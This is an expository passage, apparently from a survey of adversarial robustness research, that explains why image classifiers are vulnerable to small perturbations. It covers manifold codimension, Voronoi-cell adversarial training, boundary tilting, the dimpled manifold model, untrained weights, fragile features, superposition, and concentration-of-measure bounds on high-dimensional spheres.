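δ ≤ R − ε.

These conditions allow training points to be twice as far apart for nearest neighbour. The conditions are sufficient for any manifold, but a particular manifold may need fewer points. To show that the gap can be real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated the exact requirements for two parallel flat pieces of dimension k at distance 2, so that R = 1.

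On a flat piece, moving off the data is perpendicular to moving along it, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. If the attacker moves straight up by ε from a data point at distance δ from the nearest training point, the distance to that training point is √(ε² + δ²). Nearest neighbour needs this to be at most 2 − ε, in case the other piece has a training point directly opposite. The ball learner needs it to be at most 1. Solving for δ gives

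nearest neighbour: δ ≤ 2√(1 − ε)

ball learner: δ ≤ √(1 − ε²).

The first spacing is 2/√(1 + ε) times the second. Covering a k-dimensional piece at spacing δ takes a number of points proportional to 1/δᵏ, so the ball learner needs about (2/√(1 + ε))ᵏ times as many points. Since ε is less than 1, this ratio is more than 2^(k/2). When ε is 0.5, the ratio is 2.7 for a surface and about 135 for a 10-dimensional manifold, roughly the dimension that several studies estimate for MNIST.

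The formula for the number of covering points holds only up to a constant factor, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), restating the theorem in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, claimed only that the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^(k/2). The ratio depends on the dimension of the data, not on the codimension, so it is the same for two surfaces in three-dimensional space as for two surfaces in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

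### How little of the neighbourhood the balls fill

Codimension affects what share of the volume of the tubular neighbourhood of radius ε is filled by balls of the same radius around the n training points.

Let V_d be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The n balls together have a volume of at most nV_dεᵈ, with equality if none of them overlap. The neighbourhood contains, at every data point, a ball of radius ε in the d − k normal directions. For a flat manifold of k-dimensional volume A, its volume is therefore at least A·V_(d−k)·ε^(d−k). Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the same lower bound for curved manifolds, provided ε is small enough that the perpendicular balls don't run into one another. Dividing gives

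share filled ≤ (V_d / V_(d−k)) · nεᵏ / A.

For large codimension, V_d / V_(d−k) is close to (2π/(d − k))^(k/2), which goes to zero as the codimension grows. So for any fixed number of training points, the balls fill almost none of the neighbourhood when the codimension is large enough.

For a surface (k = 2), V_d / V_(d−2) is exactly 2π/d. If the training points lie on a square grid and the centre of each square is exactly ε from the nearest training points, the grid spacing is √2·ε and each training point accounts for an area of 2ε². The ε-balls around the training points then fill at most (2π/d)·ε²/(2ε²) = π/d of the surface's ε-neighbourhood. This bound is 31% at d = 10, 3% at d = 100 and 0.6% at d = 500, although the balls cover the whole surface in every case. For a 10-dimensional flat manifold in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, the same calculation gives about three parts in a billion.

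Covering the neighbourhood around the data would take far more balls than covering the data itself. On a square with sides of length 20, balls of radius 1 around a grid of 225 training points cover the square, whatever the input dimension d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that covering every point within distance 1 of the square takes at least 400·d/(2π) such balls, which is about 32,000 at d = 500. They compare this with Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who showed for a simple model with Gaussian classes that robust learning can require on the order of √d times as many samples as ordinary learning.

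If the balls have to be centred on the square, even 32,000 is too few. No finite number covers everything, because a point exactly 1 above the square is within distance 1 of only the point directly beneath it.

This difficulty arises only because the balls have the same radius as the attacker's budget. If the learner correctly classifies everything within distance 1 of each training point and the attacker can move a point by only 0.5, the spacing condition for parallel planes is δ ≤ √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87, at any input dimension. Adversarial training with balls larger than the expected attack therefore avoids the dependence on codimension, as long as the balls don't reach another class and the network is correct throughout them.

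### Parallel planes in experiments

The PLANES dataset, which tests these predictions, consists of two parallel squares with sides of length 20, placed a distance of 2 apart in spaces of increasing dimension. The training points form the grid just described, with 225 points per square. The test points are at the centres of the grid squares, as far as possible from the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained the same small networks as for CIRCLES, this time against PGD with an l2 budget of 1, and then attacked them with BIM.

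Adversarial examples still existed at budgets below 1, and the budget needed to produce them shrank as the codimension grew. Nearest neighbour labelled everything correctly at every budget and codimension. Denser grids of 1,682 points (a 0.5-cover) and 6,498 points (a 0.25-cover) made the networks more robust, mainly at low codimension. Even with 6,498 points, adversarial training didn't match nearest neighbour with 450.

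PLANES is an easy case for nearest neighbour. The dataset's description implies that both squares carry the same grid, so each training point has a partner directly opposite. A point less than 1 above the lower square is closer to the lower point in each pair, so the nearest-neighbour boundary is exactly the decision axis. The condition for parallel planes also covers less favourable placements of the training points, so at a spacing of 1 it guarantees robustness only up to a budget of 0.75.

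The results for the denser grids also fit the theory less well than they first appear to. At any codimension, a true ball learner with balls of radius 1 would resist every budget up to √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, with 1,682 points, and up to 0.97 with 6,498. The extra points helped the actual networks much less at high codimension, which suggests that the networks were making mistakes inside the balls as well as in the gaps between them.

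Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found a likely reason in a network trained on a two-dimensional version of PLANES. The gradient of its loss was almost zero everywhere except near the decision axis. Away from the data, the gradient also curved sideways, so PGD wasted part of its budget moving parallel to the data. FGSM and BIM, which don't use the size of the gradient, both reached the decision axis. The network had adapted to the attack used in training. When that attack misses errors inside the balls, training does not penalize them.

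Real networks also do better than the ball learner outside the balls, where they don't behave arbitrarily. Apart from near-duplicates, a CIFAR-10 test photograph differs from every training photograph by more than 8/255 in at least one coordinate, so it lies outside all the balls. A learner that gave arbitrary labels there could do no better than chance on test photographs, but the network that Mądry and colleagues trained did far better, even under attack.

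How far a learner generalizes depends on which boundaries it tends to learn. On PLANES, a linear classifier that maximizes its distance from the training points finds the flat boundary halfway between the squares at any codimension, using only the 450 points and no adversarial training. The theorems on samples therefore describe only what follows from classifying correctly inside the balls. They don't give the number of samples that adversarial training needs in practice, which depends on how the network behaves between the balls.

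### Nearest neighbour on MNIST

Nearest neighbour also looked robust on MNIST at first. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used BIM to make l∞ adversarial examples against an ordinary network and against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, then tested nearest neighbour on both sets. It did much better than the ordinary network on the examples made against that network. On the examples made against the adversarially trained network, it was about as accurate as that network for perturbations up to 0.3, the limit used in training, and much more accurate beyond it. At 0.5, nearest neighbour labelled 78% of the examples correctly, while the adversarially trained network labelled none correctly.

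The 78% measures how well adversarial examples made for one classifier transfer to another. It can't be robust accuracy, because an attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every MNIST image into the same uniform grey. Any classifier gives that grey image a single label, so under the best possible attack it can classify at most one class correctly, or about 11% of the test images.

They also designed an attack on nearest neighbour, the one that turned a 0 into an apparent 8. At each step it finds the closest training images, then moves the input away from those in the correct class and towards those in other classes. This attack fooled nearest neighbour but not the robust network. Since the two classifiers failed on different examples, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggested combining them.

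Another of their attacks uses no gradients. It moves each test image towards every other test image in turn, as far as the budget allows, and checks whether the label changes. At an l∞ budget of 0.3, this reduced the robust network's accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.79% for the best published attack that used full knowledge of the network.

### Adversarial training in Voronoi cells

The two learners differ because they extend the training labels over different regions. The ball learner uses balls of equal size. Nearest neighbour uses Voronoi cells, where the cell of a training point x contains every input closer to x than to any other training point. On densely sampled data, these cells are narrow along the manifold and long in the normal directions, so together they fill the whole neighbourhood at any codimension.

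Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore proposed in 2019 to let the attack used in training search the Voronoi cell instead of a ball:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in the cell of x of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The objective is otherwise the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The cells limit the perturbation, so there is no budget to choose. A training point's cell extends only a short way toward a nearby class and is large if other classes are far away. Cells of different classes never overlap, whereas balls do if the budget is too large.

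An exact search would have to compare x′ with every other training point, so the algorithm simplifies the problem in two ways. It compares x′ only with the ten nearest training points in each of the other classes, since nothing is gained by keeping the attack away from points with the same label. In l2 the cells are convex, and it is possible to project a point back into its cell after each step, as PGD does with a ball. In other norms they may not be convex, and the algorithm uses a simpler rule:

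1. Start at the training point x.
2. Compute a step that increases the loss.
3. If the step would bring x′ closer to one of the selected points than to x, stop. Otherwise, take the step and repeat.
4. Update the network on the final x′ with the label of x.

On PLANES, training with Voronoi cells gave better robustness than training with balls at both reported codimensions. Robustness here is the normalized area under the curve of accuracy against budget, which is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the largest tested. The area was 0.99 with Voronoi cells and 0.94 with balls at codimension 10, and 0.92 and 0.87 at codimension 500. Accuracy still fell as codimension rose, although the cells leave no gaps, which again suggests that the attack used in training doesn't find every error in the region it searches.

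On MNIST, the Voronoi network matched the one from Mądry and colleagues up to an l∞ budget of 0.3. At 0.4 it labelled 76.3% of test images correctly, compared with 2.6%, and its area over the whole range was 0.81, compared with 0.67. Much of this advantage comes from the older network's training budget of 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network by the older method with a budget of 0.4, its area after 150 passes through the data was 0.76, which removes about two thirds of the difference. That network was less accurate than the Voronoi network at budgets up to 0.3, and its accuracy still fell sharply beyond 0.4.

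On CIFAR-10, the two methods tied at 0.29. The Voronoi network was less accurate on unchanged photographs and more accurate under large changes. This may be because photographs cover their manifold much more sparsely than digits do. Voronoi cells are long in the directions normal to the manifold only when the training points are dense, and a cell built from a few distant neighbours may include images that no longer fit the label.

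These figures come only from FGSM and BIM, because AutoAttack appeared a year later. Each is the lower of the two accuracies at a given budget. The 2018 experiments on PLANES had already shown that a network can adapt to one iterative attack and remain vulnerable to others, so 76.3% is best treated as an upper limit.

### How many flat pieces a boundary needs

A ReLU network computes a linear function in each of many regions, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces, at most one per region. The boundary needs more pieces to follow a curved decision axis more closely.

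For circles of radius 1 and 3, the boundary is a polygon that goes around the inner circle without crossing the outer one. A straight piece reaches farthest when it touches the inner circle at its midpoint and ends on the outer circle. Seen from the centre, it then spans an angle of 2·arccos(1/3), or 141 degrees, so a triangle is enough. A boundary that is robust to a budget of ε has to fit into the narrower ring between radius 1 + ε and radius 3 − ε. It needs at least

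π / arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε))

pieces, rounded up:

| Budget ε | Smallest number of pieces |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 23 |
| 0.999 | 71 |

The number of pieces grows without limit as ε approaches 1, the reach of the decision axis, but slowly. Reducing the gap between ε and 1 by a factor of ten multiplies the number of pieces by about three.

In d dimensions, the effect is much stronger. Let τ = 1 − ε be the room left on each side of the decision axis, which is a sphere of radius 2. The boundary surrounds a sphere of radius 2 − τ, so its area is at least the area of that sphere. Each flat piece has to fit between radius 2 − τ and radius 2 + τ, and by Pythagoras's theorem it lies within a disc of radius √((2 + τ)² − (2 − τ)²) = √(8τ). Dividing the area of the sphere by the area of the disc gives a lower bound on the number of pieces, and it is proportional, apart from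 a slowly growing factor, to

((2 − τ) / √(8τ))^(d−1).

At d = 100 and a budget of 0.9, the bound is about 6 × 10³³ pieces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's printed formula gives a larger bound, about 10³⁶, because it uses the radius of the decision axis, 2, where their proof requires the smaller radius 2 − τ. Either way, the bound grows exponentially in d only for large budgets. At d = 100, the corrected bound is less than one piece for budgets below about 0.64, so it rules nothing out there.

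A network can have 10³³ regions with far fewer than 10³³ units, because each unit in the first hidden layer can split many existing regions in two. One layer of 120 units can split a 100-dimensional space into about 10³⁶ regions. Putting the regions in the right places takes more units, but not exponentially many. A network can approximate the squared distance from the centre by replacing the square of each coordinate with a line that has a couple of dozen bends, then adding the results. With roughly 2,500 hidden units in a single layer, this keeps the boundary within 0.1 of the decision axis at d = 100. The theorem therefore supports the observation by Mądry and colleagues that larger networks can be more robust, but it doesn't show that robustness requires networks of impractical size.

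Network size also doesn't explain the failures in the experiments with circles and planes. For PLANES, a single flat piece is enough at any codimension. The networks had 100 hidden units to build it with, but training produced a different boundary.

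## Why training leaves the boundary close to the data

Researchers disagree about why training leaves the boundary close to the data when a more distant one would also separate the classes. Some think training does little to control the boundary's position in regions away from the data. Others think a close boundary makes the classifier more accurate, because it lets the classifier use small differences between the classes that people overlook.

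### Tilting a flat boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, observed that a linear classifier's boundary can tilt along any direction in which the data hardly vary, with almost no effect on the labels of real data. Suppose that images have only two coordinates, x and y. All images of one class have x = −1 and all images of the other have x = 1. In both classes, y has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The boundary x = 0 is at distance 1 from both class means. Tilting it by an angle θ gives the line

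x cos θ + y sin θ = 0,

which is only cos θ from each mean. An image with x = 1 gets the wrong label only if its y is below −cos θ / sin θ.

| Tilt θ | Distance from class mean to boundary | Images mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0% |
| 88° | 0.035 | 0.02% |
| 89° | 0.017 | 4% |

At 80 degrees, the shortest attack on the mean image (1, 0) reaches the boundary at (0.97, −0.17). The image has barely moved towards the other class, but its y is now 17 standard deviations from the mean.

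Tanay and Griffin measure a classifier's tilt relative to the nearest centroid classifier, which gives each input the label of the closer class mean. If the boundary passes midway between the means, the strength of the adversarial examples, as they define it, equals the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest centroid classifier. In one of their examples, the data is normally distributed with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels assigned to only 0.2% of the data.

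A classifier's boundary doesn't necessarily tilt, even when tilting wouldn't make it less accurate on the data. Tanay and Griffin devised a toy problem in which the left half of each 100 by 100 image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes its distance from the training points. It gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and people would also place a grey image between the classes. The 5,000 pixels on the right always share one value, so they never vary in 4,999 directions, and the SVM's boundary didn't tilt along any of these.

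When a linear classifier can't separate the training data perfectly, the tilt of its boundary depends on regularization, which penalizes large weights. Under strong regularization, an SVM approaches the nearest centroid classifier. Under weak regularization, its boundary tilts along low-variance directions to fit individual training images, which creates strong adversarial examples without improving accuracy on new images. Tanay and Griffin distinguish this wasteful tilt from the tilt that the most accurate classifier needs.

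### The dimpled manifold

Deep networks can also bend their boundaries, as Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel describe in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They picture the image manifold as a horizontal sheet in three-dimensional space, with the two classes arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. A robust boundary would consist of vertical walls between the squares. In their model, training instead produces a boundary that stays close to the whole sheet, passing just below one class and just above the other.

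They argue that this happens in two phases. Before training, the boundary might lie well above the sheet in some region. All the images there are on the same side of it, so one class has the right label and the other has the wrong one. In the first phase, called clinging, training mainly corrects the wrong labels, which pulls the boundary down towards the sheet. In the slower dimpling phase, training bends the boundary slightly around the images to put each one on its correct side. These dimples can be shallow if the network's score changes steeply across the sheet, because an image very close to the boundary can then still get a confident label. But a steep score also means that a very small change to an image is enough to move it across the boundary.

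Shamir and colleagues observed both phases directly in small networks trained on points from a line in two dimensions and from a plane in three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. They note that the boundary was already close before training began, so in high dimensions clinging only partly explains why it is close.

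They also ran PGD attacks that could move only along the image manifold or only off it. They estimated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs them. Off-manifold attacks needed changes only 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks did. On-manifold attacks needed changes about four to six times as large, and these changes were often meaningful to people. One attack turned an aeroplane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings.

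These results rule out a boundary perpendicular to the manifold, because on-manifold attacks would then be as short as unrestricted ones. They are weaker evidence for the model's other claim, that the score is steepest roughly perpendicular to the manifold. That is because even if the score's gradient pointed in a random direction in n dimensions, an attack confined to k of them would typically need a change √(n/k) times as large.

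| Images | n | k | On-manifold distance relative to unrestricted | Expected with a random gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which the gradient points off the manifold more than expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the lengths of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of ordinary perturbations. The steepness off the manifold could therefore be partly left over from the random initial weights.

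### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that such a remnant survives in a simple network. The network has m hidden units and computes the score

N(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(wᵢ·x, 0),

whose sign gives the label. Training adjusts only the weight vectors wᵢ. The output weights uᵢ stay at 1/√m or −1/√m. Each coordinate of wᵢ starts at a random value with variance 1/d, a standard choice for d input dimensions. All the data lie in a flat subspace P through the origin with codimension ℓ.

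Each training input x adds a multiple of x to wᵢ, or leaves wᵢ unchanged if the unit is inactive. Since x lies in P, the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes. This part has ℓ random coordinates of variance 1/d, so its length is about √(ℓ/d).

At a data point where k units are active, the slope of the score off the subspace is the sum of k of these perpendicular parts, each multiplied by 1/√m or −1/√m. The perpendicular parts have no effect on training, so they remain random relative to which units are active. Their sum therefore grows like a random walk, and its length is about

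√(kℓ / (md)).

Melamed and colleagues prove that the slope is at least 1/√2 times this value with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and ℓ is close to d, the slope is about 0.7. If the slope stays constant, a score of 3 would then fall to zero after a step of about 4.2. When each coordinate is about 1 in size, an input has length of about 28 in MNIST's 784 dimensions and about 388 in ImageNet's 150,528, but the step is about 4.2 in both.

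The slope may change as the input moves and units switch on or off, so a second theorem constructs an actual adversarial example. To lower a positive score, the attacker adds up the perpendicular parts of all units with negative output weights and subtracts those of all units with positive ones. When ℓ is much larger than m, these random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so moving along the combined vector raises the input to every negative unit without raising the input to any positive unit. The same direction works for every data point with a positive score, and the opposite direction works for those with a negative score.

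This theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it therefore covers only networks with at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their proof method, and the result about the slope doesn't require it.

The CIRCLES data lie in a plane, so the weights for directions perpendicular to that plane also received no gradient in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's networks. This helps explain why those networks didn't learn the robust boundary they could represent. It doesn't explain why robustness kept falling up to codimension 500, because √(ℓ/d) is already 0.90 in 11 dimensions and cannot exceed 1.

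### Smaller starting weights and weight penalties

The proof suggests two remedies, both of which shrink the untrained weights. One is to reduce the initial variance of the weights from 1/d to 1/(2d²), which lowers the slope off the subspace to at most 1/√d. By this estimate, an attacker then needs a change comparable in size to the input.

The other remedy is an l2 penalty on the weights during training. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ, and no gradient from the data counteracts the shrinkage. If ηλ is 0.0001, reaching the same limit on the slope in 784 dimensions takes about 37,000 steps, so a small penalty or a short training run may leave much of the original slope.

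Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. Dividing the initial first-layer weights by a larger factor increased the distance to the boundary for off-subspace and unrestricted attacks. The distance for attacks within the subspace hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

In deeper networks, the gradients for a fully connected first layer are still multiples of the input, so without a penalty, its perpendicular weights also stay fixed. The proof doesn't show how later layers amplify or cancel the effect of these weights. The argument is harder to apply to convolutional networks, because their first-layer filters cover only small patches of an image. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and natural patches probably vary in all 27 directions, so none of these weights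 would be entirely untrained.

Real images also don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, so the remaining directions still contain some variation and therefore some gradient. Even a one-dimensional manifold can curve through every dimension of the input space. Melamed and colleagues leave the extension to general manifolds as an open problem.

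Besides leaving some weights untrained, training can produce a fragile network through implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Melamed and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Vardi and colleagues for two-layer ReLU networks trained on a limited number of nearly perpendicular points. In this setting, gradient descent with infinitely small steps tends towards networks with a large margin relative to the size of their weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network it can converge to is vulnerable at every training point. The result doesn't require the data to lie in a subspace, but it assumes unlimited training time and covers only the training points.

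### Aligning gradients with the data

If steepness off the manifold causes the vulnerability, training could penalize it directly. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training already does this by removing the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (Geyer, Bell and colleagues, 2023) tested the reverse, whether aligning gradients with the data makes a network robust.

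In one experiment, researchers projected MNIST onto its first 28 principal components, so that the manifold was flat and known exactly. They then trained a small network with a penalty equal to the length of the input gradient divided by the length of its projection onto the manifold. This penalty is smallest when the gradient lies entirely along the manifold.

The penalty slightly improved robustness to FGSM, but the gain against PGD was too small for Geyer and colleagues to call the network robust. Adversarial training worked much better, and it also made the gradients more aligned, as the 2019 conjecture predicts. Adding the penalty to adversarial training helped further against FGSM but not against PGD.

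Geyer and colleagues suggest that a linear description of the manifold protects only against linear attacks. The penalty's design may also matter. The penalty depends on the gradient's direction, not its length, so a network can satisfy it and still have a very steep score. It also applies only at the training images, and PGD can reach nearby points where the gradient has a different direction. The weak result is therefore stronger evidence against this penalty than against the idea that off-manifold steepness causes vulnerability.

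### Perturbations that predict the label

In the accounts based on untrained weights, the steepness off the manifold is useless to the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of a network's sensitivity to small changes in the input improves its accuracy. The paper defines a feature as any function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates with the label after an attacker makes the worst permitted change.

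A small change to the two-coordinate example shows how a useful feature can be fragile. Suppose x now has a standard deviation of 0.5 around its means of −1 and 1, while y keeps its standard deviation of 0.01 but has means of −0.02 in the first class and 0.02 in the second. Either coordinate alone now gives the correct label for 97.7% of images. The most accurate classifier multiplies each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 for x and 200 for y. It is right 99.8% of the time, but its boundary tilts by 89 degrees and passes only 0.04 from the class means. This is Tanay and Griffin's useful kind of tilt, and ordinary training can be expected to produce it because it improves accuracy.

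To find out whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class.
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Add the changed image to a new training set, with the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network on this set alone and test it on unchanged images with their correct labels.

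When the target classes were chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by guessing. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong label. A network that learned only what people see in these images would mislabel almost the whole test set, yet the new network scored 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores for the two versions were 87.9% and 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps classify ordinary images.

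Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mostly kept the features used by an adversarially trained network. They started from unrelated images and altered each one until its activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of a chosen training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on this set was substantially robust. When they built the set using an ordinary network instead of the robust one, the resulting classifier had good accuracy but almost no robustness. So vulnerability depends partly on the features in the training data, as well as on how the network learns.

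Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Goh found that randomly chosen labels let a small amount of robust information leak into the training set. This leak can't explain the 43.7% result, because the robust features in that version of the training set point to the wrong class. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and are useless for training a new one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that useful but fragile features are one cause of vulnerability.

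Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of the relabelling experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary runs just below the cat images and just above the images of another class. The attack pushes the cats down across the boundary and the other images up across it. A second network, trained on the moved images with their new labels, has to separate high points labelled "cat" from low points with the other label. Its boundary ends up close to the first one, so the original cats are on the correct side. This shows how one network's boundary can be passed on to another, but it doesn't explain why the first boundary classified new images correctly. Shamir and colleagues regard this account and the fragile-features account as complementary, and loosely identify fragile features with off-manifold directions.

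Whether adversarial examples transfer between networks helps separate the explanations. Networks trained on the same data should learn similar useful features, so attacks on those features should transfer. Consistent with this, Ilyas and colleagues found that network designs that learned more from a ResNet-50's relabelled images were also fooled more often by its adversarial examples. But untrained weights differ randomly between networks, so attacks that exploit only those weights should rarely transfer. Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem for their model.

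Some adversarial examples seem to exploit features of the data, while others seem to exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the second kind "adversarial bugs". Nakkiran's examples are of this kind, as would be any that depend only on untrained weights.

### Features in superposition

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. A layer with n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than n features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Activating one feature then partly activates others, which is called interference. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can increase it by activating many together.

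If 100 features share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, any two of their directions have a cosine of about 0.2. An attacker who changes 99 of them by 0.05 each, with the right signs, shifts the network's reading of the remaining feature by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1. The total change has a length of only 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced both. In larger networks, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on more and less robust versions of the image classifier ResNet18. These autoencoders try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was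 more accurate for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. The result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a robust network stops using fragile features and so has fewer to store.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism in more detail in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their synthetic task, each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could check whether a perturbation changed the true label. In 1,000 attempts, they found no adversarial examples for a network with as many hidden dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, the class directions overlapped and attacks succeeded.

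The task may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations across all classes led the networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues studied image classifiers by narrowing the layer before the class scores in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used the overlaps between class vectors to predict how each attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have far more feature dimensions than classes and are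 still easy to fool, so overlap between class vectors can't be the main cause of their vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but Stevinson and colleagues mostly leave those layers to future work. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

One of their results suggests that a penalty that removes untrained weights may also crowd the features together. In a vision transformer without a narrowed layer, they raised weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions the features effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation describes how attacks work rather than how often they succeed, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger weight decay makes the network easier to fool.

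## Errors on the data manifold and the limits set by high dimension

Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so the empty space around the data can't explain them. They arise because almost every classifier mislabels a small share of the data, and in high dimensions those errors can be close to nearly every point the classifier labels correctly.

### Distances on a high-dimensional sphere

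The squared coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions add up to 1, so they average 1/n, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions this is 0.045, and about 95% of the sphere lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. This is an example of concentration of measure.

It follows that no set covering half the sphere can stay far from the other half. According to the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, the points within ε of such a set cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within ε of a hemisphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, combine this with a known lower bound for the hemisphere:

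share within ε ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

Suppose a classifier labels half of the unit sphere "cat" and the other half "dog", in any pattern. For dimension n = 500 and distance ε = 0.1, at least 94.8% of the sphere is either labelled "dog" or within 0.1 of a point labelled "dog". At most 5.2% of the sphere can therefore be labelled "cat" and lie farther than 0.1 from every "dog" point. For comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

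### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The inner sphere, of radius 1, is one class, and the outer sphere, of radius 1.3, is the other. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

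They then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so each altered point still belonged to its original class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, but it found none in fewer than 100 dimensions.

To explain this, Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any classifier. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that it mislabels. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

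Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof relies on a known theorem that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap around one pole is the farthest from the other points on average. The rest is a matter of finding where the cap begins.

For example, suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere in 500 dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point is approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. It exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins at height 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104. Most points are close to height zero, so they are about 0.104 from the cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, the average distance along the surface from a random point to a cap covering the same share is 1.37.

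Making the classifier more accurate increases the distance very slowly:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error, n = 500 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 |

Doubling the distance from 0.104 requires an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum the bound allows.

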